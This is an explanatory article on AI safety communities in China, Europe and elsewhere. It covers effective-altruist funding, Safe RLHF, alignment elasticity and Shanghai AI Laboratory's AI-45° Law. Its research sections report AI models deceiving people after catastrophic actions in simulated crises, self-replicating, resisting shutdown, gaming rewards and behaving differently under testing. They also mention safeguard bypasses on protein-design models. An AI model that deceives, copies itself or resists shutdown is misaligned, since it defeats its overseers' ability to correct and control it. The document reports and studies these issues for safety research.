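# AI safety communities in China, Europe and other regions outside the effective-altruist tradition

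## The effective-altruist field and what other roots would mean

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. Researchers pursue it in universities, companies, charities and government institutes. In the United States and Britain, much of the field grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. The movement supplied many of the field's early ideas, people and funds. Observers usually trace other AI safety communities to different origins. These communities include computer science groups at Chinese universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the scholars and officials behind China's AI rules, specialists in rights and product safety in Europe, and younger groups elsewhere in Asia, in Africa and in Latin America.

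People disagree about what "AI safety" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from the simplest definition, that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. This definition covers a study of biased hiring software as fully as a study of machines that resist being switched off. They favour it, but observe that many people in the field describe their goal as averting catastrophe from future systems. Effective altruism did much to spread that narrower usage.

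### From charity to extinction

Effective altruism took shape around 2010 among Oxford philosophers and American donors who wanted to compare good causes by their results. Its members ask how large a problem is, how few people work on it and how much an extra dollar or career would change, then favour the causes that score best. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compare the movement's work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and argue that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how its members justify their giving.

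AI rose up the ranking through longtermism, the view that the interests of people who may live in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as living ones, and that there could be enormously more of them if humanity survives. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, so even a small cut in its probability has a huge expected value. In a hypothetical case where the future may hold a trillion lives, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives in expectation. On this arithmetic, global poverty becomes "a rounding error", in the words of Berkey, an early effective altruist quoted in 34th Street (2026), a University of Pennsylvania student magazine. Longtermists had identified biosecurity as an extinction risk by 2014, years before COVID-19, but they now rank AI above it.

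Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to two writers who made the case for AI in particular, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom, a philosopher, held that a machine far more intelligent than people could turn out so well or so badly that work on its goals had to come first. Yudkowsky expects any superintelligence built with current methods to escape control and end humanity. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned these fears into tasks engineers could start on. One was preventing reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the job the score was supposed to measure.

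The movement also has an economic argument. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from its main career adviser, 80,000 Hours, treats protection from extinction as a global public good. Everyone benefits from it equally, but the company or country that slows down to provide it bears the whole burden. Markets and governments will therefore provide too little of it, which is why the movement's members think their money and careers do more good here than elsewhere.

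Critics dispute the priorities more than the arithmetic. The most common complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, is that attention to improbable catastrophes takes talent and money away from addressing harms that AI already causes, mostly to people with little power. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru goes further in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), blaming the movement for driving a race to build the harmful systems it claims to fear.

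The case for AI safety depends less on longtermism than it once did. If AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years, it threatens people alive now, so people can care about the risk without considering future generations. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post from the field's largest donor, argues for spending more and faster mainly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and because the field should be ready for a possible wave of new donations. The post adds that most of the work is worth doing even if such AI takes longer to arrive, but it makes no appeal to the far future.

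### Recruitment and training

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI safety field sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It sketches an invented but typical student who joins a campus reading group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company and spends evenings on forum posts about making language models safer. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes a similar route, from university groups such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, through workshops and shared offices such as Constellation and LISA, to grants from sympathetic donors.

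Much of this happened outside university departments. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that this helped the field avoid some of academia's bad habits but may also have deprived it of some of academia's strengths. It also left the field's funding vulnerable to changes in the wealth of a few rich people. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into the field through his FTX Future Fund, which dissolved within the year when his exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues note that the community continued after the fund's collapse.

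### Who pays for it now

The most detailed public count of donors is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund is a small grant-making platform and one of the funders in the count. Three donors expect to give the most this year.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | A post by a Coefficient grantmaker |
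| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate, from more than $130 million of grants in preparation in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target in hiring material that Longview has since taken down |

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who still provide most of its money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, joined to research global health and was at first a little sceptical of its interest in AI, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Longview mainly advises other wealthy donors on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, so its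 money comes from an AI company rather than the effective-altruist donors.

These sums are rough. Manifund reached $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient's funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's own figure for 2025 is $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024, but it covers only technical safety, security and field-building. Both sources give a total of about $1 billion for 2026. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November, so its $250 million is the least certain of the three figures.

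Coefficient, which has one main pair of donors, accounts for about 72 per cent of the 2025 money from the thirteen funders in Manifund's table and about 54 per cent of what they expect to give in 2026. Some grants appear in two rows, and the table covers only philanthropy, leaving out government institutes and the companies' own safety teams.

### What the field works on

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on advisers from more than thirty countries, defines four concepts that recur throughout the field's work.

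Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, for example by planning a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Alignment is a system's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions or values. Bengio and colleagues allow these to be the intentions or values of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The choice matters because a model that does exactly what a bomb-maker asks is aligned with its user even though it endangers everyone else.

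An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might ask a model for help with a step in making a pathogen, or give it a computer network to break into. Such tests have become harder to trust because models now more often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so testers can miss a dangerous ability.

AI developers have built these concepts into their safety policies. In a typical policy, the company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises stronger protection against theft and misuse once a model comes close to having it. Some companies also promise to stop development if they cannot provide that protection. The American testing organisation METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies and finds that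 they most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions for halting development. The companies include Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but none from China. Microsoft and Amazon are also included, which shows how far the field's priorities have spread beyond effective altruists.

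Many British and American researchers who worry about AI never belonged to this field. Those in AI ethics study fairness, accountability and the harm that deployed systems do to particular groups. Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration between the two camps in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. They sorted papers by keywords, though, and about half of the researchers with two or more papers matched keywords from both lists, so many individuals have worked on both kinds of topic.

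Safety engineers form another tradition, with methods from aircraft, railways and chemical plants. The glossary of the report by Bengio and colleagues includes two of these methods: the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use, and systems-theoretic process analysis, which looks for ways that interactions between parts and people could cause accidents even when no part fails. John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, was a senior adviser to the report. A European or Asian group that talks about AI safety in these terms may have learned them from engineering rather than from effective altruism.

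### Ideas, people and money

A community can therefore have effective-altruist roots in three senses, and it may have them in one sense without the others.

A community has effective-altruist roots in its ideas if its members took their reason for working on AI from the movement, above all the claim that extinction or a comparable disaster outweighs other harms. This is hard to establish because the fear is older than the movement. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate the people who made them. Somebody in Beijing or Paris who worries about loss of control may have started worrying after reading Wiener or science fiction, or after watching AI systems fail. Better evidence than the fear alone would be the movement's characteristic reasoning, such as ranking causes by scale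 and neglect, or citations that lead back to its writers.

In the second sense, a group has effective-altruist roots if its founders or staff came through the movement's forums, career advice or training programmes. Biographies can show this, but self-description is a poor guide. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the movement's forum, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety. One person's history also doesn't determine the character of their employer. 80,000 Hours lists DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team among the places where its readers might do safety research, but the movement did not create either company.

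Funding is the easiest connection to document, at least where donors publish their grants, but how much it shows about a donor's influence depends on how the grant came about. A donor who answers an application may pay for work that would have had the same aims anyway. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruiting post by a Coefficient grantmaker, instead describes staff identifying a gap, finding a founder and helping set up the organisation they want. The donor's ideas shape an organisation founded this way, but hardly affect the work of an established professor who receives a travel grant.

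### One Chinese word for safety and security

Translation also complicates comparisons with China. Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", while English usage in the field separates them, though not very cleanly. Bengio and colleagues call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malfunction or malicious use, and secure if it withstands technical interference such as hacking or theft. *Anquan* covers both senses and more. As the magazine Sixth Tone explains, it includes human control over AI, cybersecurity and content security, meaning the regulatory aim of keeping forbidden material out of published output.

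Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security", and they choose differently. When CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft Chinese standard for generative AI, it mostly wrote "safety", although the Chinese drafters' own English title used "security". In CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, the title of the final version contains both "Cybersecurity" and "Safety". About five years earlier, DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) presented a Chinese think tank's white paper as being about "AI security", but the paper's account of public fears begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which most English writers would consider a safety topic.

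The choice can change what companies appear to have promised. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of *anquan* commitments, which the English version called commitments on "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took them as a sign that Chinese and Western developers agree on safeguards against catastrophe. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects that ten of the signatories also contributed to a national standard whose list of risks starts with political content. Both readings can be right, since a company can test for both kinds of risk. Chinese uses *anquan* for tests of whether a model helps with a biological weapon and for tests of whether it gives a forbidden political answer, so a reader has to look at the questions to know which kind a company has run.

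## Chinese university groups: safety as a machine-learning problem

In Chinese universities, AI safety is mostly a branch of machine learning, the field that builds systems by training them on data instead of writing out their rules. Researchers turn a worry, such as a chatbot helping a poisoner, into something they can measure and train against. They publish new training methods and build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for comparing models. OpenEval, a benchmark from Tianjin University, includes tests for power-seeking and self-awareness.

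OpenEval appears in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a slightly old but useful census of the field by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation with an office in Beijing. Its staff collected papers by Chinese researchers, mostly on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The last two or three names on a paper usually belong to the people who guided the work, so they counted a group as important if one of its members held such a place on at least three papers in a year. Eleven groups qualified, most of them at universities, though this method measures how much a group publishes better than how good its work is. Output rose from about six papers a month in mid-2023 to nearly fifteen by spring 2024. Alignment was the most popular topic, while few papers tried to explain what happens inside large models.

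Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University works on training methods that make models behave as people intend, and on why those methods fail. At Tsinghua University, Huang Minlie leads the Conversational AI group and the Foundation Model Research Center. Concordia AI counted them as one group because he led the relevant work at both. Another Tsinghua group specialises in attacks, and has tested how well Google's and OpenAI's chatbots withstand doctored images. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, heads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

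The language-processing group at Fudan University in Shanghai has worked on making models forget harmful material and on marking machine-written text so that it can be recognised. Other computer scientists at Fudan drew wider attention by claiming that AI systems can copy themselves. Zeng Yi, who works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body with its own university, asks more philosophical questions than the other groups do. He and Yao also take part in Chinese AI policy.

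### The Peking survey and its four aims

The fullest account of safety as a technical subject is *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), by Yang's group and collaborators in Hong Kong, Britain and the United States. It defines alignment much as the *International AI Safety Report* does, and focuses more on what a system is trying to do than on how capable it is.

They trace most failures either to reward hacking, in which a system games its score, or to goal misgeneralisation, in which it learns a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. In the video game CoinRun, for example, a trained agent often runs to the end of the level and ignores the coin if testers have moved it. The agent is still skilful, but it has learned to reach the end of the level instead of collecting coins.

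An aligned system should meet four aims, which the survey abbreviates to RICE.

| Aim | What it requires | A failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The system behaves as intended in unfamiliar or hostile conditions | A cleverly worded prompt gets a model to help with something harmful |
| Interpretability | People can understand the system's reasoning, and the system does not conceal it | A model behaves well in tests while hiding what it is doing |
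| Controllability | People can direct the system and step in when necessary | A system resists shutdown or a change to its goals |
| Ethicality | The system respects society's norms and values | A system treats one group of people worse than another |

Ji and colleagues call these intermediate objectives, which serve alignment and are not ends in themselves. One technique can serve several objectives. For example, red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, mainly serves robustness and ethicality but also helps with controllability.

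The survey divides alignment work into forward and backward alignment. Forward alignment means training a system to behave well, using people's feedback and preparing it for situations that its training data did not cover. Backward alignment means checking the trained system by testing it and studying its internals, and governing its use through company rules, outside audits and law. The results of these checks then guide the next round of training, so the survey treats government regulation as one stage of an engineering cycle.

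Ethicality is the hardest of the four to turn into a training target, because someone has to choose the values. The survey says that universal human values may not exist and suggests looking for values that recur across cultures. A team at Beijing Foreign Studies University instead used an official list, building a bilingual test from the state's Core Socialist Values, which include prosperity, equality and patriotism. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #20*, the team identified the artificial neurons that were active for each value and switched them off to see how the model's support for that value changed. The method would work equally well with another country's list.

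The survey's reasons for working on alignment are close to those of the Western field. Ji and colleagues argue that catastrophe becomes a serious possibility if people build superintelligent systems that pursue large-scale goals in conflict with human ones, and people lose control of the future as a result. They cite Bostrom and the 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Much of their vocabulary also comes from Western alignment researchers, including "corrigibility", the property of not resisting correction or shutdown. The survey has since influenced Western work too. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) takes up the survey's four aims and argues that systems with an internal model of cause and effect could meet them better, partly because they could explain why an action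 threatens a particular value.

### Safe RLHF, step by step

Developers commonly align chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developers train a separate reward model to predict those choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

A single score has to cover both helpfulness and safety, which often conflict. If somebody asks how to commit a crime, a thorough answer is helpful but dangerous. People who have to choose the "better" answer between that and a refusal will weigh the two qualities differently. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), the best-known training method from the Peking group, separates judgements of helpfulness and safety from the start.

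Workers first mark each answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The scheme comes from *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset from the same group, in which helpfulness scores showed no significant correlation with the safety labels. When workers judged the two qualities separately, they agreed with one another 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety, against 61.65 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

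Dai and colleagues use these labels to train two models. The reward model gives each answer a score R, which is higher for more helpful answers. The cost model gives it a score C, which is higher for more harmful answers. C should be positive if the answer is harmful and negative if it is harmless.

The chatbot's training then becomes a problem of getting as much of one thing as possible while keeping another within a limit:

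maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

Here E means the average over many questions and answers, and d is a number the developers choose. A larger d makes the limit stricter. Dai and colleagues solve the problem with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard mathematical device that turns a limit into an adjustable penalty. The multiplier, λ, sets how heavily harm counts against an answer, and the chatbot in effect learns to give answers with a high value of R − λC.

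The paper's example of the conflict is a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Answer A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while answer B does what the user asked. Workers should rank B as more helpful and A as less harmful. The scores below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Answer | R | C | R − λC when λ = 0 | When λ = 0.5 | When λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (refuses) | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
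| B (complies) | 3 | +2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If harm has no price, training favours B. At a price of 0.5 the answers tie, and above that A wins.

The method finds λ during training. Suppose the chatbot gives each answer half the time and the developers have set d to 1. The average cost is 0, so E[C] + d equals 1, which breaks the limit. The algorithm raises λ, and once λ passes 0.5 the chatbot learns to refuse more often. When B makes up less than a quarter of the answers, the chatbot is below the limit, so λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. The two effects balance at λ = 0.5, with B making up a quarter of the answers.

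Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead. As the example shows, very safe answers can then make up for some harmful ones. Setting d to 2 would make the chatbot in the example refuse every time, but in a real system, which answers many kinds of questions, such a strict setting could also make it refuse harmless requests.

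Dai and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA model, which they trained in three rounds. From the second round, researchers attacked the chatbot to find new questions that it handled badly. According to human labellers, the share of harmful answers on the test questions fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Human judges also rated the final version about 364 points higher for helpfulness and about 238 points higher for harmlessness on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players.

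The team also tried fixing the penalty for harm in advance, at seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high penalties improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate values of 1 and 2 gave worse results than the adjustable penalty. GPT-4 judged this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the human ratings.

The fall to 2.45 per cent is large, but it applies to a small 2023 model answering one question at a time. The researchers wrote part of the test themselves, basing it on the same 14 categories they had used for the training labels. The cost model classified only about 86 per cent of answers correctly by the third round. The method also measures harm only in the text of an answer, so it could miss damage that an AI agent does during a long task through a series of steps that each look harmless.

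Researchers are still revising the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that handle images as well as text, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing penalty with a fixed one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several other variants, including HC-RLHF, which addresses the weakness of relying on averages by requiring high confidence that the chatbot meets its safety limit. The paper's own method leaves the original model unchanged and balances helpfulness against harm as the model writes its answer.

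### Why safety training wears off

A method like Safe RLHF is less useful if someone can easily undo its effects. Researchers already knew that a small amount of further training could make a safe model unsafe again, sometimes even when the new data was harmless. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), another paper from Yang's group, proposed an explanation.

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, in a stage called pre-training. Alignment comes later and uses far less data. Ji and colleagues argue that further training disturbs what a model learned from a small dataset much more than what it learned from a large one. They compare the small and large datasets to a soft spring and a stiff spring joined end to end. When the pair is pulled, the soft spring stretches further. Similarly, the change in how well the model fits each dataset is roughly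 inversely proportional to the dataset's size. If the pre-training data were 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, a little extra training would change the model's fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pre-training data. The proof relies on an assumption about how the data is distributed, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation.

They call the effect elasticity and tested it in two ways. The first test looked for "resistance", a tendency to keep the behaviour learned in pre-training. The word describes a statistical pattern and does not mean that the model wants anything. They trained three Llama models on ordinary alignment data and saved a copy of each model after each third of the data. Then they trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones, and compared how hard it was to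 train in each direction.

Going backwards was easier in all 27 comparisons, as measured by training loss, the error a model makes in predicting the text it is learning. The difference varied widely. In one case the loss was 0.2268 going backwards and 0.3229 going forwards, but in another it was 0.1719 and 0.1721. On the safety data, seven of the nine differences were below 0.015. Loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so a small difference could come mostly from the answers themselves rather than the model's history.

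The second test is more persuasive because it measured behaviour. Ji and colleagues gave models between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then between 100 and 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. They ran the same experiment with positive and negative film reviews. Models given more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster once the bad examples began. The decline then slowed as the models approached their pre-training behaviour. This "rebound" was stronger in models with more pre-training data and in larger models (the versions compared had 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters).

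If the trend continues, safety training will become easier to undo as models grow. But these models were small, and Ji and colleagues did not follow the effect through all of pre-training and alignment because of the cost. The finding matters most for open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, so the developer cannot stop a user from training them further.

Chinese university groups have since tried to make safety training harder to reverse. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes two attempts from 2025. Researchers at Peking and Tsinghua developed a way to erase harmful knowledge from a model's internal representations, which they say prevents later training from recovering it. A team at South China University of Technology taught models to answer dangerous questions with harmless but irrelevant text, such as instructions for making coffee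 in response to a question about bombs. If an attacker then trains such a model to be harmful, the model loses much of its general ability to follow instructions, so the attacker gains little.

### Tests of dangerous behaviour

Since 2024 these groups have also paid more attention to what AI systems might do on their own. Peking University led the paper *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, to which two Concordia AI staff contributed, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*. Researchers at Peking and four other universities used 429 known toxins and viral proteins to test AI models that design proteins, and bypassed the models' safeguards in up to 70 per cent of attempts.

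Andrew Yao's two institutes contributed to *Nuclear Deployed*, a study of AI agents in simulated crises. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the researchers ran 14,400 simulations with 12 leading models, in situations such as wars and pandemics where the goals of being helpful, honest and harmless conflicted. Many of the models chose a catastrophic action without any malicious instruction and then tried to hide it. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous and more deceptive. Because the researchers designed the scenarios to create such conflicts, the results show that the behaviour is possible but give little idea of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

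Fudan researchers also tested whether AI systems can self-replicate, which means making a working copy of themselves without human help. Many researchers consider this a red line, a capability that an AI system must never have, because people may be unable to shut down a system that keeps making copies. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reported that two systems had already crossed it. One used Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, both open-weight models that were less capable than the leading systems of the time. Three months later, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported the same ability in 11 of 32 systems and found that it increased with general capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested some of their own models on related tasks and judged the risk to be minimal.

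Both conclusions could be correct. Fudan measured whether a system could copy itself in a test, but the risk also depends on whether it would try to do so in normal use and whether the copies would survive attempts to remove them. The 2024 paper's warning that AI systems could form a species and conspire against humanity goes well beyond its experiments. Still, the team was right to test weaker, freely available models, because checks on a company's own best systems would not reveal a problem in these models.

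Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested whether models would try to copy themselves without being told to. Its researchers placed 21 models in realistic working situations where this might happen, such as a sudden overload. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, more than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. This makes Fudan's concern more plausible, although these tests were also simulations.

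### Zeng Yi's alternative to one-way control

Safe RLHF and the survey's four aims both assume that people decide what a machine should value and that the machine learns it. Zeng Yi expects this to fail once machines become much more intelligent than their supervisors. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes "co-alignment", in which people and advanced AI systems develop their values together. The goal is symbiosis, a lasting society in which humans and AI systems live together and humans may no longer be the most intelligent members. Yang Yaodong of the Peking group co-wrote the paper, so Zeng's ideas and the group's engineering do not come from rival camps.

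Part of the case is practical. RLHF works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, and they may be unable to judge the work of a superintelligence. Some researchers hope to have weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Zeng and colleagues reply that a stronger system could deceive its supervisor without being caught, and that a superintelligence would have no clear reason to keep accepting lessons from a weaker system.

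Zeng and colleagues also argue that current training does not produce real morality, drawing on Wang Yangming, a Chinese philosopher of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. In their reading of his teaching, an AI system contains neither good nor evil before training and contains both after learning from human data. Human feedback is supposed to teach it the difference, but they believe that learning the difference requires understanding, which requires a sense of self, and that current systems have neither.

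Their answer combines outside supervision with moral development within the system. Automated tools would look for conflicts between the system's values and human ones, explain them, and help people correct them. Developers would also give the system a sense of itself and of how its actions affect others. It would then learn to work out what people think and feel, and eventually to care about their interests as its own. Zeng and colleagues compare this to raising a child, and want it to begin while AI is still weak enough to control.

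People would also have to change. The authors expect very advanced AI systems to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. Under the proposed principles, humans should adapt their laws and respect the AI systems' privacy, the systems should be altruistic and accept constraints, and both should respect different kinds of intelligence.

In the short term, this differs less from human control than it first appears. Zeng and colleagues leave the final decision to humans and set red lines that no system may cross. Their principles of symbiosis apply only to AI with at least human-level general intelligence. The main disagreement is about what should happen after that. Zeng and colleagues see no good reason for a superintelligence to keep conventional human values, and they think people's values must change too.

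The proposal has little experimental support so far. Zeng and colleagues cite early studies in which simple agents put others' interests before their own, but nobody knows whether empathy built this way would survive in a far more capable system. They also acknowledge that the ability to understand other minds would help a system deceive people. A sense of self is risky too, because a system that values its own existence has a reason to avoid being switched off. This conflicts with the Peking survey's aim of controllability, which requires that a system not resist shutdown. Zeng and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would have better reasons to live peacefully with people if both sides had shaped the values they lived by, but they offer no guarantee that it would.

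Others at the Chinese Academy of Sciences are trying to extend human supervision instead. With researchers from the technology company Xiaohongshu, they proposed that when an AI system's work is too difficult to assess, people should judge critiques of it, or critiques of those critiques. Concordia AI reports that people often judged a critique of a critique more easily and accurately than the original answer. However, current AI models struggled to criticise their own work in this way.

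## Shanghai AI Laboratory: safety should rise with capability

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that builds AI models, including the InternLM family of language models, and tests other developers' models for dangerous abilities. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also works at Tsinghua University.

In November 2024 the AI safety institutes of nine countries and the European Union met as a network for the first time. These government-backed bodies study AI risk and test models for it. China did not send one. The *Profile* by MERICS, a German think tank that specialises in China, described the laboratory as an important player whether Beijing picked a single institution or set up a network. China chose a network, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the laboratory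 is one of the CnAISDA members that evaluate AI systems for risk.

A developer that also tests its competitors' models has reasons to judge them harshly or its own leniently. Shanghai AI Laboratory has published two large risk reports, in 2025 and 2026, but did not test its own InternLM models in either.

### The AI-45° Law

University groups in China mostly study one kind of failure at a time. The laboratory also has a general thesis, which it calls the AI-45° Law, that safety and capability should ideally improve at the same rate. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a graph, with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, where successive AI systems would ideally follow a 45-degree diagonal. Zhou co-wrote the paper with three others.

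The "law" is a recommendation, and Yang and colleagues believe the industry isn't following it. They think capability has outpaced safety, leaving AI far below the diagonal in a state they call "crippled". They allow developers to depart from the line within a defined range, but don't say what that range is.

Yang and colleagues put their red lines, meaning outcomes that could be catastrophic and irreversible, at the bottom right of the graph, where systems are very capable and poorly safeguarded. They take five from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists: AI systems that copy or improve themselves without permission, seek power, help to make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. A yellow line marks an earlier warning point. Basic testing would be enough until a system crosses it, after which developers would need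 stricter safeguards and stronger evidence that they work.

The paper proposes three layers of safety techniques to keep safety rising with capability. The layers are based on computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation," which distinguishes between noticing a pattern, predicting the effect of an action, and imagining what would have happened if things had been different.

| Layer | Question it corresponds to | Examples of techniques |
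|---|---|---|
| Approximate alignment | What is it? | Training on approved answers; making a model forget private or harmful data |
| Intervenable | What will happen if we change this? | Human feedback; altering a model's internal features to see what they do |
| Reflectable | What would have happened after a different choice? | Giving a system a model of the world; having it review its own values and decisions |

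Some of these techniques build safety into the system itself, and others check or constrain it from outside. The paper also defines five levels of trustworthiness, which cover, in order, how a system perceives, reasons, makes decisions, acts on its own, and works with people or other systems. Higher levels depend more on the third layer. In December 2024, Yang and colleagues placed most leading models on the first level and a preview of OpenAI's o1 on the second, because o1 checked safety rules while reasoning.

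The paper's layers match Pearl's ladder only loosely, because his rungs describe what a reasoner can work out, while some of the layers describe what engineers do to a model. Training on approved answers and training on human feedback both change the model, yet the paper puts the first on the bottom layer and the second on the middle one. The layers are more useful as a list of research areas than as a theory of why one technique is safer than another.

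### The case for the diagonal

Yang and colleagues' best argument is about what happens when developers leave safety until last. Engineers patch each weakness after somebody finds it, and the patches rarely carry over to other systems. A defence for image recognition may do nothing for speech recognition. Red teams find only the attacks they think of trying, people can remove watermarks, and filters added to a finished model often make it less useful. The faster capability grows, the more patching there is to do. A developer who plans for safety and capability together from the start has a reason to pay for safety research before a dangerous ability appears.

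An ambitious developer can also accept the thesis, because it doesn't treat progress itself as the problem. That may explain its appeal to an institute whose work includes building models. But the thesis leaves open whether a developer who has fallen below the diagonal should return to it by slowing down or by doing more safety work, and Yang and colleagues don't say what should happen if the safety work fails.

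A more basic objection is that there is no agreed scale for safety. Suppose a new model raises a developer's score on a capability test from 60 to 80 out of 100, while the share of dangerous requests it handles safely rises from 90 to 95 per cent. Capability rose four times as fast as safety in points, but the rates of wrong answers and unsafe responses both halved, from 40 to 20 per cent and from 10 to 5 per cent. The model is therefore well below the 45-degree line if progress is measured in points, but exactly on it if progress is measured by the proportional fall in errors. The angle also depends on the units. If the developer measured safety out of 1,000 instead of 100, a path at 45 degrees would become one at about 84.

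The paper gives no unit for either axis. The laboratory has its own large safety test, *SALAD-Bench* (2024), with about 30,000 questions. It sorts harms into 6 domains, 16 tasks and 66 categories, and can also test methods of attacking and defending models. But if a model improves in 60 categories and gets worse in the other 6, somebody has to decide how much each category matters before anyone can say whether the model is safer overall. A question-and-answer benchmark also can't show what an AI agent will do with tools and a long task.

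Supporters could reply that the diagonal is only a picture, and that developers need a rule about which safeguards each level of capability requires. This is a good reply, but supporters who make it give up the claim that safety and capability should rise at the same rate.

### SafeWork-R1

The laboratory has also tried to show by experiment that a model can be made safer without becoming less capable. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model that reasons about both text and images. After its initial training, the laboratory trained the model further with a method called SafeLadder, which uses successive rounds of reinforcement learning. Automated verifiers judge the model's answers against several principles, and these judgments guide what it learns.

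The researchers report that the model's safety and general reasoning improved together, although many people regard the two as competing goals. They also found that more efficient reasoning went along with better safety. After training, the model can search through possible answers and reconsider them, a second model can steer its output towards stated values, and users can correct mistakes by editing its written reasoning.

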